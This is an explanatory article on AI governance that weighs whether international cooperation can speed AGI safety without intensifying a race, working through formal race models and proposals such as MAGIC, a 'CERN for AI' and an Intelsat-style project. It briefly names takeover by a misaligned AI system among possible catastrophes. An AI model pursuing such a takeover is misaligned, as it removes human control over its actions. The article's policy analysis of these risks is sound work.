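# Whether international cooperation can speed safe AGI development without worsening the race

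## What would it mean to speed up safe AGI without speeding up the race?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and the United States government describes AI as a race that it must win. Much of AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and agreements should steer AI, concerns how such a race affects safety. Cooperation is one proposed remedy. If countries and scientific disciplines pooled their work, they might learn how to make AGI safe sooner than any of them would alone. But pooling could also bring AGI sooner, or frighten those outside the effort into hurrying. Whether cooperation can speed up safety without these effects depends partly on the facts and partly on what people mean by "cooperation", "safe" and "race".

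### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much capability they require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require proficiency at least equal to that of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count proficiency at most cognitive tasks as enough. Expected dates vary even more. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few writers maintain that it already exists. *Frontier AI* means the most capable systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with each generation of models.

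*Race dynamics*, which game theorists have modelled formally, are the pressure on each developer to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a narrower concept, in which an actor *races to AGI* when the wish to get there before others is the main driver of its decisions about frontier AI. Such an actor has reason both to avoid rules that slow it down and to slow its competitors. A developer that isn't racing in this sense may still feel enough pressure to cut back on safety. For example, a laboratory that would gladly spend another six months on testing may skip that testing if it thinks a competitor will.

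A *lead* is how far one developer is ahead of the next, in time or in capability. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, said that frontier US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The same lead in time is a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If progress doubles in speed, a rival who is still six months behind is roughly twice as far behind in capability.

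*Shared progress* means knowledge, tools, computing power or models that one participant makes available to others. It includes both a published method for detecting deception in a model and access to a data centre, which have very different effects on the time available for safety work.

### Where the time for safety comes from

That time is the *safety margin*, or how long people have to make a system safe before someone builds or deploys it. The first of its two sources is the time before the capability exists. While nobody can build AGI, everyone has this time, including careless developers, without giving anything up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" of this time, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as their designers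 intend.

The other source of time is a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer that could build AGI while its nearest rival still cannot may hold off and test for as long as the lead lasts. Only the leader has this time, and it has to choose to use it that way. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale in November 2026, when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei also wants tighter American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek), he argues that keeping the lead over China would give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

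Cooperation can push the time until AGI exists and the size of the leader's lead in different directions. Sharing a better training method with every developer shortens the time to AGI, and also shrinks the lead if the recipients were behind. An agreement that slows everyone equally lengthens the time to AGI and may leave the lead unchanged. A programme among allies might bring AGI sooner while widening the gap between them and outsiders. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that leads in order to raise safety standards draws others into competing both over standards and to build the most powerful system.

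### Four kinds of cooperation

People who favour cooperation on AGI may mean any of four things. The most ambitious is building it together, with several countries putting researchers, money and computing power into a joint programme under common governance. Designs vary widely, but the members would share the means of making AI more capable, so the programme would probably bring AGI closer for them while giving them less reason to race one another.

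Joint safety research is narrower. Participants share ways to test and align models or monitor them in use, but each continues to build its own systems. This approach is attractive because safety methods may be easy to copy. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "Race to the Top", relies on other companies being able to adopt technical safety innovations once they are published. Some of this work also makes models more capable or more useful, though the size of that effect probably varies by method.

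Exchanging warnings and standards takes even less trust. One government tells another about a dangerous incident, or several agree on what a test must cover before a company releases a model. The hotline for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing is an example. Such exchanges may help developers notice trouble earlier and use existing safety methods, though they don't create new ones.

Parties can also agree to *pacing*, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Amodei has proposed that American law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models. A limit between countries needs *verification*, or ways for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement, but it does not require the parties to share any technology for building AI.

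Actual proposals combine different kinds of cooperation. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, along with as much coordination with authoritarian governments as is possible. Combining these measures may be politically sensible, but it makes it easy to misapply evidence about one to another. A successful hotline is weak evidence that a joint laboratory would work, and a scientific collaboration that got results quickly may be a poor guide to whether a treaty meant to slow development would succeed.

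### A test with two dates

A crude test helps to keep the effects apart. Let *C* be the number of months until some developer, anywhere, can build AGI. Let *S* be the number of months until methods adequate to make it safe exist. If *S* is larger than *C*, safety is late by *S* − *C* months. Now suppose a programme changes the two figures to *C′* and *S′*. It helps if

*S* − *S′* > *C* − *C′*,

that is, if it brings safety methods forward by more months than it brings capability forward. The table works through two cases with invented numbers, which are not forecasts of anything.

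| | Months until capability | Months until adequate safety methods | Safety is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 36 | 48 | 12 months |
| Programme A | 30 | 36 | 6 months |
| Programme B | 20 | 36 | 16 months |

Programme A brings AGI six months sooner but is still an improvement, because it brings safety methods a full year sooner. Programme B makes the same year of safety progress but leaves the world worse off than having no programme. With safety methods arriving a year sooner, a programme breaks even if AGI arrives at 24 months. Whether a programme helps therefore depends on how far it moves both dates, so neither its safety achievements nor an earlier AGI date is enough to judge it.

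The test restates, in calendar dates, a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their argument against racing. Carlsmith compares the *capability frontier*, the level of capability that a developer has reached, with the *safety range*, the level that it can develop or deploy safely. The danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the range. His model also includes *capability restraint*, the ability to stop when that is about to happen, which the two dates leave out. This matters because programme A still leaves six months in which somebody could build AGI and nobody could make it safe. A developer with an eight-month lead could wait them out. On Amodei's account of present leads, an American company might be far enough ahead of its Chinese competitors to do this, but not of its American ones, which would have to wait too. A programme that passes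 the test shortens the dangerous period, but developers still have to exercise restraint until it ends.

The dates may also be linked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly set out the opposing argument that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may come to need their help with the research. Amodei accepts something like this about the past. He writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If the dependence is strong, delaying capability delays safety too. To use invented numbers again, a twelve-month delay that also sets safety methods back by nine months gains only three months.

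Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that pace matters at every level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Both arguments can be right, and which matters more depends on whether safety researchers most need better models or more time with the ones they have. Amodei now describes current models as a gold mine of insight, which suggests that they currently need time more, though this is one executive's judgement and the balance could shift again.

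Much also depends on what each date covers. *C* is set by whichever developer gets there first, so assessing a programme means considering how those outside it will react. If an outside rival is alarmed and invests heavily, *C* can come earlier even though the programme shared nothing with that rival. *S* covers more than alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that AGI could bring, and technical alignment by itself removes only one, a takeover by a misaligned system. The remaining dangers include deliberate misuse by whoever controls an AGI and a preventive war to stop a rival from getting one. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time, which research cannot easily shorten. For that part of safety, a faster joint programme might bring *C* forward while leaving *S* where it was.

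### The pace in late 2026

Nobody knows the true value of *C*, and the evidence on how fast it is shrinking is mixed. The leading developers are mostly American. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve major models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), while TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a new flagship from Alibaba in China over the same weeks. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.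 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four human hours at 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March, yet the company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A later METR update showed continued exponential gains on some tasks but weakness on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's internal data, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

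### The main positions

Supporters of a joint programme hold that countries building AGI together would have less reason to race and could put more effort into safety. By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead to allow time for caution, and would also limit the pace of development. Others would share little beyond safety work, so that rivals gain protection but not capability. Rendall and colleagues, who judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond AGI), want the United States to put safety first, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent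 AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

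## Why does a race reduce safety, and what would cooperation have to change?

A race reduces safety because precautions take time and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a short mathematical model of this tradeoff, which much later work extends or criticizes. The model is crude, but it separates the factors that cooperation could change, some of which conflict.

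### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). This *s* is different from the date *S* in the previous section. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

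A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The model measures this lead in units of safety. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower, if it took as much care as the leader, could draw level by accepting a chance of disaster 20 percentage points higher. Suppose the leader has chosen safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). If it instead cuts its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, it wins and can expect almost *s* − Δ. Undercutting pays when

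*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* > Δ.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without making undercutting worthwhile, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Choosing any less safety would add risk and gain the leader nothing. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a limiting case of a more general model. The paper also gives the follower's choice, which is 1 − *e* times the leader's safety, where *e* is the enmity. When the lead is smaller than the enmity, these choices give the leader and follower equal scores. The leader wins the tie, but would lose if it chose any more safety.

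### Sharing narrows the lead as well as the enmity

Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries and merging into joint projects among the ways to lower enmity, but they do not model how sharing affects the lead. A leader that shares useful technology with a follower reduces its lead (Δ) as well as enmity (*e*), and safety depends on the ratio between them. In the table, the lead starts at 0.2 and enmity at the highest level the model allows, and sharing is assumed to halve the lead. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of change matters.

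| | Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Sharing, enmity falls a little | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Sharing, enmity halves | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Sharing, enmity falls a lot | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

Sharing capability helps only if enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead. This is hard to achieve because a new method can close a technical gap quickly, while trust between rival governments probably takes much longer to build. The exception is a leader whose lead exceeds the follower's enmity, because it already takes full precautions and has some lead to spare. With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.4, it could give away a third of its lead without reducing safety. It is hard to know whether any real developer is in this position, because nobody has measured leads in these units.

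Safety methods affect a different part of the model, the range of capabilities. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets this range as the difficulty of building advanced AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If a new method halves the speed lost for each unit of safety, a follower has to give up twice as much safety to make up the same ground. In the example without sharing, this has the same effect as doubling the lead, and safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 even though the teams dislike each other as much as before. The gain is smaller if the method also makes the follower more capable.

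Rivals may also be able to lower enmity without the leader giving up its lead. A windfall clause, which is a firm's advance promise to share any enormous profits from AI, makes losing the race less damaging without handing over technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain limits.

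### Merging teams

A merger is more drastic than sharing, because two of the racers become one. Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B 0.7 and team C 0.3, and enmity is 1. A's lead over B is 0.2, so its safety is 0.2. If A and B merge into a team as capable as A was, its closest rival is C, so its lead and its safety both rise to 0.6.

On average, merging the top two teams doubles the relevant lead, because Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum µ, which makes the average gap between neighbouring teams the same throughout the ranking. When *n* teams know one another's capabilities and µ is below *e*, average safety is µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five.

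The gain from merging teams depends on which teams merge. If B and C pool their work and reach 0.8, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.1. The gain also depends on how much each team minds losing to the others. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity appears in the derivation above. Suppose B is A's ally, with an enmity of 0.3, and C is A's rival, with an enmity of 1. B would tolerate safety of up to 0.67 from A before undercutting it, and C up to 0.6, so C already sets the limit. Merging A and B leaves safety at 0.6. On this reasoning, a joint programme among allies may do little to slow the race unless it also changes the lead over the rival outside it, or how much that rival minds losing.

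Mergers also have to be complete. If the members keep separate projects and each hopes to finish first, they still count as separate teams in the model.

More teams usually mean more danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this always holds when every team knows all the teams' capabilities and when no team knows any, even its own. When each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger. With enmity at 1 and µ at 3, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent for two teams and 50 per cent for five. At µ = 10, it falls from 1.3 per cent for two teams to 0.5 per cent for five. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

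### Knowing where rivals stand

Exchanging information can do harm in the model, although it sounds like the least controversial form of cooperation. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. Cutting corners matters more than skill when µ is low, and less when it is high.

| Chance of disaster with two teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
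|---|---|---|---|
| Low µ (0.4), enmity 0.5 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| High µ (3), enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add to the danger. Under private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak, whereas under public knowledge it is dangerous if the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak shrinks much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge.

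All this assumes that the state with the highest score always wins. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state with a lower score may still win, and a parameter called *decisiveness* sets how reliably a small advantage brings victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds by more. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one set of simulations with strong enmity, that threshold is about 6. Below it, states that know they are close gain too little from recklessness and quickly become more careful, while a state that merely suspects it is behind keeps taking risks.

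The race for intercontinental missiles in the 1950s is one illustration of the model. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of missiles possible by 1959. The United States built up in response. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Disclosure had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. They do suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on how close the rivals turn out to be, which neither side can know before disclosing.

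Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. If so, exchanging information about capabilities becomes riskier as AGI approaches. But this holds only if each side makes a single choice that it cannot revise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The firms can agree to keep a safe pace and resume racing if one of them breaks the agreement. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. When firms deploy new models some time after building them, a firm that breaks the agreement gains a head start before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for a middle range of risk, pacing collapses once this delay exceeds a certain length. Information about a rival's progress can therefore worsen a race when there is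 no agreement, but firms need it to sustain one.

### When a safer technology makes a more dangerous race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making safety easier to achieve can backfire, although it always helps in the basic model. In the paper's model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without danger, so waiting has value.

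Making the powerful version safer has two effects. Each use of it is less likely to end in disaster, but more states are willing to use it. This second effect is *risk compensation*. In one example with a leader, a laggard and fairly low enmity (0.3), the outcome turns on the chance that a single use of the powerful version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. If they draw level, they deploy the weaker version.
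- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but both will use the powerful version if they draw level.
- Below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

An improvement that lowers the danger from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore makes the whole race more likely to end in disaster. Further improvements reduce the total risk, because by then the states are already behaving as recklessly as they can. By the same reasoning, safety research shared between bitter rivals is more likely to reduce the risk than the same research shared between milder competitors, because bitter rivals are more likely to be using the dangerous version already.

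Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or to work on making a weaker version safe so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that sharing safety research is generally harmful, but their result means that cooperation on safety needs some check on deployment, at least while the improvements are partial.

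Safety research is more helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a safety threshold rises at a steady rate and disaster threatens only while the more advanced firm is above it. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up gives up less growth. They compare racing with pacing, using illustrative profit parameters and a constant hazard of 0.3. Only racing is stable when safety advances at half the maximum development speed, and only pacing is stable at nine-tenths of that speed. The two papers treat different kinds of progress. A single improvement to a dangerous product tempts developers to use it, while steady, predictable progress shortens their wait.

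### What survives when the assumptions change

Armstrong and colleagues assume one prize, one winner, a single choice of safety and a disaster that hits everyone equally. Their conclusion about enmity holds up best. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes states choose more safety, whatever they know about one another. Stafford and colleagues find that enmity either increases risk or has no effect on it. A smaller prize should work in much the same way as lower enmity. In the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a race that ends safely receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, coming second is not much worse than winning, so countries have less reason to accept the extra danger of racing. The paper argues that self-interest could then lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

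Another simplification is the assumption that only the winner's care affects safety. In practice, losers run risky tests too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include the loser's safety choices in their model, both states take less care, because each is more exposed to the other's choices and benefits less from its own caution. This favours common safety standards for every developer over relying on a careful leader.

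The claim that a larger lead increases safety is much less certain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard catching up does add to the danger when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak. But when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a chance, catching up reduces the danger. Such a laggard gambles on technology it barely understands, and would be more cautious if it drew level because it could then get the same performance more safely. People seem to behave similarly in at least one laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A safe move in the game advances a player by 1, while an unsafe move advances them by 1.5 but carries a growing risk of a setback (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Volunteers in such a game are very different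 from governments or AI companies, but the result gives some reason to doubt that laggards simply give up.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, challenges the claim about leads more directly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing everything would reduce the lead to zero and safety with it, because rivals who are level at one moment can still win the prize with a little recklessness. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them slow down to the pace they would choose together. The rivals stay level whatever they do, so nobody can get ahead by hurrying, and each laboratory bears the full danger that its own research adds. A single transfer of technology has the effect in the table above, while continuous and complete sharing could remove the reason to race.

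Gan acknowledges that real releases fall well short of this, because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals. His figures are one author's illustrations, and several inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the main case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the danger it imposes on others. The contest's share falls to 44 per cent if the assumed danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Restraint by one laboratory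 achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when developers can revise their choices, whether they race depends on the danger and on what they expect of each other. The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, instead treats AI development like a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer stable, and a firm would slow down even if its rival did not. In between, racing and pacing (slowing down) are both stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448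 if it races. The leader no longer has this small reason to race if it can expect the rival to slow down after catching up. Cooperation in this range mainly has to change what each side expects of the other, and need not involve sharing technology.

This result holds only if a shared disaster deters developers, which is in dispute. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the catastrophe is the same for every player, so it cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy and restrains nobody, however terrible it is. That is probably the right way to think about a developer that believes its rivals will go ahead regardless, since its own patience would then prevent little. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, and a greater danger favours restraint. Whether the danger restrains a developer therefore depends largely on whether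 it believes its own choice affects the outcome.

If a disaster harms only the developer that causes it, some of the pressure to race disappears, because nobody needs to hurry to forestall a reckless rival. Stafford and colleagues find that risk compensation and the desperate laggard remain. In the laboratory game, too, each player's unsafe choices endanger only that player. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses a simplified version in which each player must be always safe or always unsafe, and finds three ranges like those of Fudenberg and Koh. Only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk of a setback is below about 52 per cent, and only safe play is stable if it is above about 92 per cent. Between these figures, either can be stable, depending on what each player expects the other to do.

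## What would a joint international AGI programme look like, and what is the case for it?

In race models, a joint programme works like a merger, so it should reduce the danger if it removes the leader's closest rival and its members give up their own projects. Supporters also cite talent, legitimacy and shared benefits. Each argument depends on conditions that only some proposed designs meet.

### The case for building AGI together

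A single AGI project would have no competitors to race against. The philosopher William MacAskill describes such a project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He expects most of the gains to come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from limiting the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

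A monopoly requires members to close their own frontier projects, and outsiders to stay out or far behind. Even then, it may reduce racing less than it seems. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that teams inside one project could still race each other, and that regulation could reduce racing between several companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies a reason to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety work. The fair comparison for a joint programme is therefore several well-regulated projects, which would race less than today's companies do.

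Another argument for a joint programme is that it would pool talent and computing power. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, observes that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, and perhaps not the one with the most capable AI. He expects pooling to speed up capabilities too. One company's published results often surprise the others, which suggests that their private insights only partly overlap. Pooling would probably bring both AGI and adequate safety methods sooner, so its effect on safety depends heavily on what the members pool first.

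A project that is far ahead can also slow down without being overtaken. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable while AI is improving very fast. To get far enough ahead, his project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly do so in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

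This trade can be worth making even if it fails the test with two dates. In the earlier example, safety is 12 months late without a programme. If a joint programme brings capability forward by 12 months and safety by only six, safety will be 18 months late. The programme still helps if it makes developers wait at least six months longer than they otherwise would have. That requires a long lead and the will to use it. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the will would be there, because pausing might be politically harder for a project that governments set up to beat China, even with a larger lead.

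The argument from legitimacy starts from the risk that superhuman AI would pose to everybody. Brundage infers that those who bear the risk should also benefit, and that whoever builds the most dangerous systems should answer to humanity as a whole instead of to shareholders or one country's citizens. Legitimacy matters to the race because a government that trusts a project has less reason to start its own. But a government would probably not trust a joint project unless membership gave it real influence over important decisions.

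Finally, sharing the benefits should lower enmity, much as a windfall clause would. But outsiders must believe the project will keep sharing the benefits after it has AGI, when they may have little left to bargain with. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Countries outside it would therefore need credible assurances about their sovereignty as well as a share of the gains.

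### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) per training run. Member governments would require cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to prevent larger runs. Members would also monitor the supply of advanced chips and deny chips, blueprints and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

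MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable systems that were provably safe. They would move slowly towards more capable systems only after succeeding. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would work in isolated groups, under background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and could not join similar projects after leaving. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. General-purpose systems would follow, and members would share the economic gains.

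Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less of it. They also acknowledge that safety research could help make AI more powerful. For example, a way to get the same performance from a smaller opaque network would shrink the part of the system that nobody understands, but anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They do not discuss whether governments would accept any of this, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans.

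### Plans called "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre in that city. The name comes from the European physics laboratory, whose member states share expensive equipment. The term now covers projects to train frontier models, build useful applications or study safety, and these could be organised as one site, a network or a common fund.

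Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes one version, a public laboratory for safety research that would produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little commercial reason to fund. Marcus argues that it could take safety research beyond what any one firm or nation can do. The laboratory would probably not control the most capable models, so it would need companies to give it access. It might also draw safety researchers away from where frontier development happens, leaving them less able to notice new risks.

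Brundage describes a much larger project with four overlapping steps. Companies and governments would first build secure chips and data centres so that nobody could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would then work together on safety. Each company's experts would look for faults in the others' models, outside scientists would study the leading systems without being able to copy them, and everyone would agree on tests and acceptable risks. The members would combine computing power, engineers and secret methods only in the third step, to take AI far beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute the results, mostly through weaker versions of the AI.

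Brundage calls the third step the most dangerous and expects capabilities to advance faster when it begins. He still thinks even a fairly reckless version may be safer than the present course. His plan does not halt capability work inside or outside the project during the first two steps, so safety work gets a head start only in using the pooled resources. If the safety work took too long, the project could slow down only for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed.

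The project would start small. One company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Competition law may be an obstacle, and Brundage suspects that companies would need special permission from governments.

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution for the European Union and close partners, including the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The institution is meant to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the start, and eventually to be able to advance the frontier of AI responsibly. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research,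 such as work on understanding what happens inside neural networks. It would also train large general-purpose models and develop applications and hardware.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the American and Chinese camps. These countries would pool data, computing power and research to reach the frontier, then keep up with it or pass it. Public AI (2025) presents a policy brief calling for an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory under joint public and private control. The main attraction of both plans is independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

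### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar prefer another precedent, Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. MacAskill's later note turns the analogy into a draft treaty. The plan would give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run everything else, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

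The programme would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", including non-members that follow the training rules and do not attack members. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

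Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so with nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. These decisions include which company builds the AGI, what values its developers aim to give it, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

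That second condition may matter more than the first. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or slightly more than two-thirds of the votes. The other founders' agreement would then be the only formal check on the United States.

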